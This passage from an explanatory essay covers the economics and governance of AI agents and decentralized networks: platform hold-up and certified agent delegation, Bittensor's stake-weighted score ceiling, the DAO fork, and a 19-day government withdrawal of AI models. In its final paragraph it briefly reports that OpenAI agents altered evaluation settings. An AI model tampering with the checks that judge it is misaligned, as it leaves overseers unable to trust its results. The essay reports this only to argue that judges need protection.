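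In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) ask who should control this decision when the user already has an account and could do the same thing by hand. In their economic model, a user, an agent provider and a platform all invest before they bargain over the gains. The following numbers illustrate two of their arguments.

Suppose an agent provider can spend 6 points adapting its agent to a shopping platform, and the adaptation would save users 10 points of effort. If the platform can block the agent at any time, it can wait until the provider has adapted the agent and then demand half of the 10 points. The provider and its users would keep 5 points, a net loss of 1, so the provider doesn't adapt the agent. Economists call this the hold-up problem. The platform's power to block agents can prevent useful investment even if the platform never uses it.

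Giving users an unconditional right to send agents would solve this but create another problem. If the agent floods the site with requests and the platform loses 7 points, the provider and its users still gain 4, so they go ahead despite the combined loss of 3.

Zhang and Xu propose certified delegation as a compromise. The platform would have to admit agents that meet requirements such as explicit user permission, a way to withdraw it, audit records and traffic limits, but could still turn away agents that don't. If limiting traffic takes 1 point from the provider and reduces the platform's loss to 1, the provider and its users have a net gain of 3, and the total gain is 2.

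Zhang and Xu contrast two disputes to explain why no single rule suits every platform. In the one between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, the agent mainly helps users search and compare, though it may also disrupt advertising or add traffic. In the one between the messaging service WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao, an agent may read messages from people who never agreed to its involvement. Zhang and Xu use these as simplified examples and don't judge the legal claims. Their simulations use assumed values, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't estimate how much users have lost from blocking on any real platform.

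Certification would let the certifier, rather than the platform, decide which agents are admitted. AP2 already allows sellers and payment companies to rely on lists of trusted agent providers and to deal only with agents they trust. If most sellers used the same list, its keeper could exclude an agent from much of the market without handling any payments. The FIDO group that works on recognising agents has chairs from Google and OpenAI, which make agents, and a vice-chair from Amazon, which blocks them. Their opposing interests may stop any one of these companies from writing the rules to suit itself, but a small agent provider has none of their influence.

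### How Bittensor turns scores into pay

Bittensor is a blockchain network that tries to operate without a company that chooses and pays suppliers. It is divided into subnets, each devoted to a task such as generating text or predicting prices. Providers, called miners, do the work, and validators score it. The blockchain creates new tokens and distributes them according to the scores. After a redesign in February 2025, the standard split within a subnet gave miners 41%, validators 41% and the subnet's creator 18%.

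The subnet's creator sets the objective by deciding what validators should measure. Validators judge the facts, but their votes count in proportion to their stake, meaning the tokens they hold or that others have assigned to them. To stop a few validators from inflating a friend's score, the network puts a ceiling on each miner's score:

*c*ⱼ = the highest score *w* for which Σᵢ *s*ᵢ · [*w*ᵢⱼ ≥ *w*] ≥ ½

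Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the score validator *i* gives miner *j*, and *s*ᵢ is the validator's share of the stake. The bracket equals 1 if the validator's score is at least *w* and 0 otherwise. The ceiling is therefore the highest score that validators with half of the stake support. The network lowers any score above the ceiling, averages each miner's scores weighted by stake, and pays miners in proportion to their averages.

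Suppose two miners compete, and the weaker one is a friend of a large validator. That validator gives its friend 0.9 and the better miner 0.1, while all the other validators do the opposite. The table shows the friend's share of the miners' pay.

| Large validator's share of the stake | Friend's pay without a ceiling | Friend's pay with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | 15% |
| 60% | 58% | 85% |

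The ceiling works well against a dishonest minority. But once the large validator holds more than half of the stake, the same rule cuts the honest validators' scores and gives the friend more than a simple average would. Honest validators in the minority also earn less, because validators' earnings fall when their scores stray from the consensus.

The distribution of stake therefore matters more than the number of validators. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined blockchain records from all 64 subnets then active and found that stake and rewards were highly concentrated. Stake also explained rewards much better than performance did. Part of that link is deliberate, because the rules pay validators more when they have more stake, so it doesn't prove that large validators score dishonestly. But because stake is so concentrated, relatively few parties would need to agree to score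 dishonestly.

Lui and Sun suggest capping each wallet's counted stake at the 88th percentile, which would increase the number of wallets needed for a majority. A large holder could get around the cap by splitting its tokens among several wallets. To prevent that, someone would have to verify who owns each wallet, which would bring back central control over admission.

### When people override the code

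In July 2024, a thief took about $8 million worth of Bittensor's tokens from users who had installed a corrupted version of its software. In response, the Opentensor Foundation, which supported the network's development, put the network into a "safe mode" that stopped transactions. It could do this because it ran the computers that added new blocks to the chain. This gave one organisation the power to halt all payments to the thousands of miners and validators competing under a public formula.

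The foundation also had a central role in changing the rules. According to Bittensor's documentation at the time, three foundation employees proposed upgrades, and a senate of validators with large stakes voted on them. Stake therefore gave its holders influence over both the scores and the rules for using them.

Ethereum faced a similar emergency in 2016. The DAO was an investment fund run by a smart contract. Its members contributed ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on how to invest it. In June an attacker used a flaw in the contract to withdraw about 3.6 million ether. The code allowed the withdrawals, but it also prevented the attacker from spending the money for several weeks.

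Developers used the delay to write a new version of Ethereum's software that moved the fund's ether into a contract where members could claim refunds. They couldn't impose this version, because thousands of independent operators had to choose whether to install it. In *Hard Fork Completed* (2016), Buterin reported that roughly 85% of miners, who added Ethereum's blocks at the time, were using the new version. The others continued the old chain, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker kept the ether.

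The code could be overridden on both Bittensor and Ethereum, but people who disagreed had different options. Bittensor's users couldn't make transactions until the foundation allowed them. Anyone who objected to Ethereum's reversal could keep using the old chain, with the same balance as before. That balance was worth much less because most of the community had moved to the new chain, but the option to stay limited what the majority could force on everyone else.

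A case like the DAO can show that a power exists, because somebody used it, but not how often people would use it. In 2017 another software flaw froze more than 500,000 ether in wallets made by the company Parity, and Ethereum's community decided not to change the chain to release the funds. Either case alone could mislead someone about whether Ethereum would rescue victims of faulty code.

Cases are even weaker evidence about cause. Halting Bittensor probably limited the theft, but nobody can observe what would have happened without the halt. Ethereum and Bittensor also differed in age, size and technology, so comparing their responses doesn't isolate the effect of central control. And the public usually learns about emergency powers when something has gone wrong, so the known cases tend to leave out systems where those powers went unused or where nobody noticed their abuse. The simulations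 in which researchers switched off a planner are much less realistic, but they can compare the same agents with and without one.

### Depending on one model

An outside authority can also stop a system, even if nobody inside has attacked it. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the episode.

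A planner or mediator built on one of those models would have lost access to it for 19 days, even if the operator had been honest and the agents had followed every rule. Extra servers or judges running the same model wouldn't have helped.

The damage would depend on what the model did. If it judged deliveries for the escrow contract described earlier, clients would get refunds even for finished jobs whose deadlines fell within those 19 days. If it fined defectors, cooperation could survive in some games and collapse in others, as happened when Baumann and colleagues switched off their planner.

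Switching to another model would keep the system running but might change its decisions. A mediator that used to split the difference in unclear cases could start cancelling the trade instead, and agents would have to learn what to expect. The operator could reduce this risk by testing both models on the same past disputes before an emergency. Whoever decides when to switch would also gain some power over the results, particularly if one model tends to favour buyers and the other sellers.

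A second American supplier might be subject to the same kind of order. A model that the operator has downloaded to its own machines would be harder to withdraw, but the operator would have to secure it. Simple decisions may not need a language model. The regulator that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested on colluding sellers used fixed thresholds, so it could have kept detecting violations and imposing fines without one.

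Agents can also interfere with the judging. OpenAI agents altered evaluation settings in July 2026, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). A replacement judge would need protection from the agents it judges as well as from the loss of its supplier.
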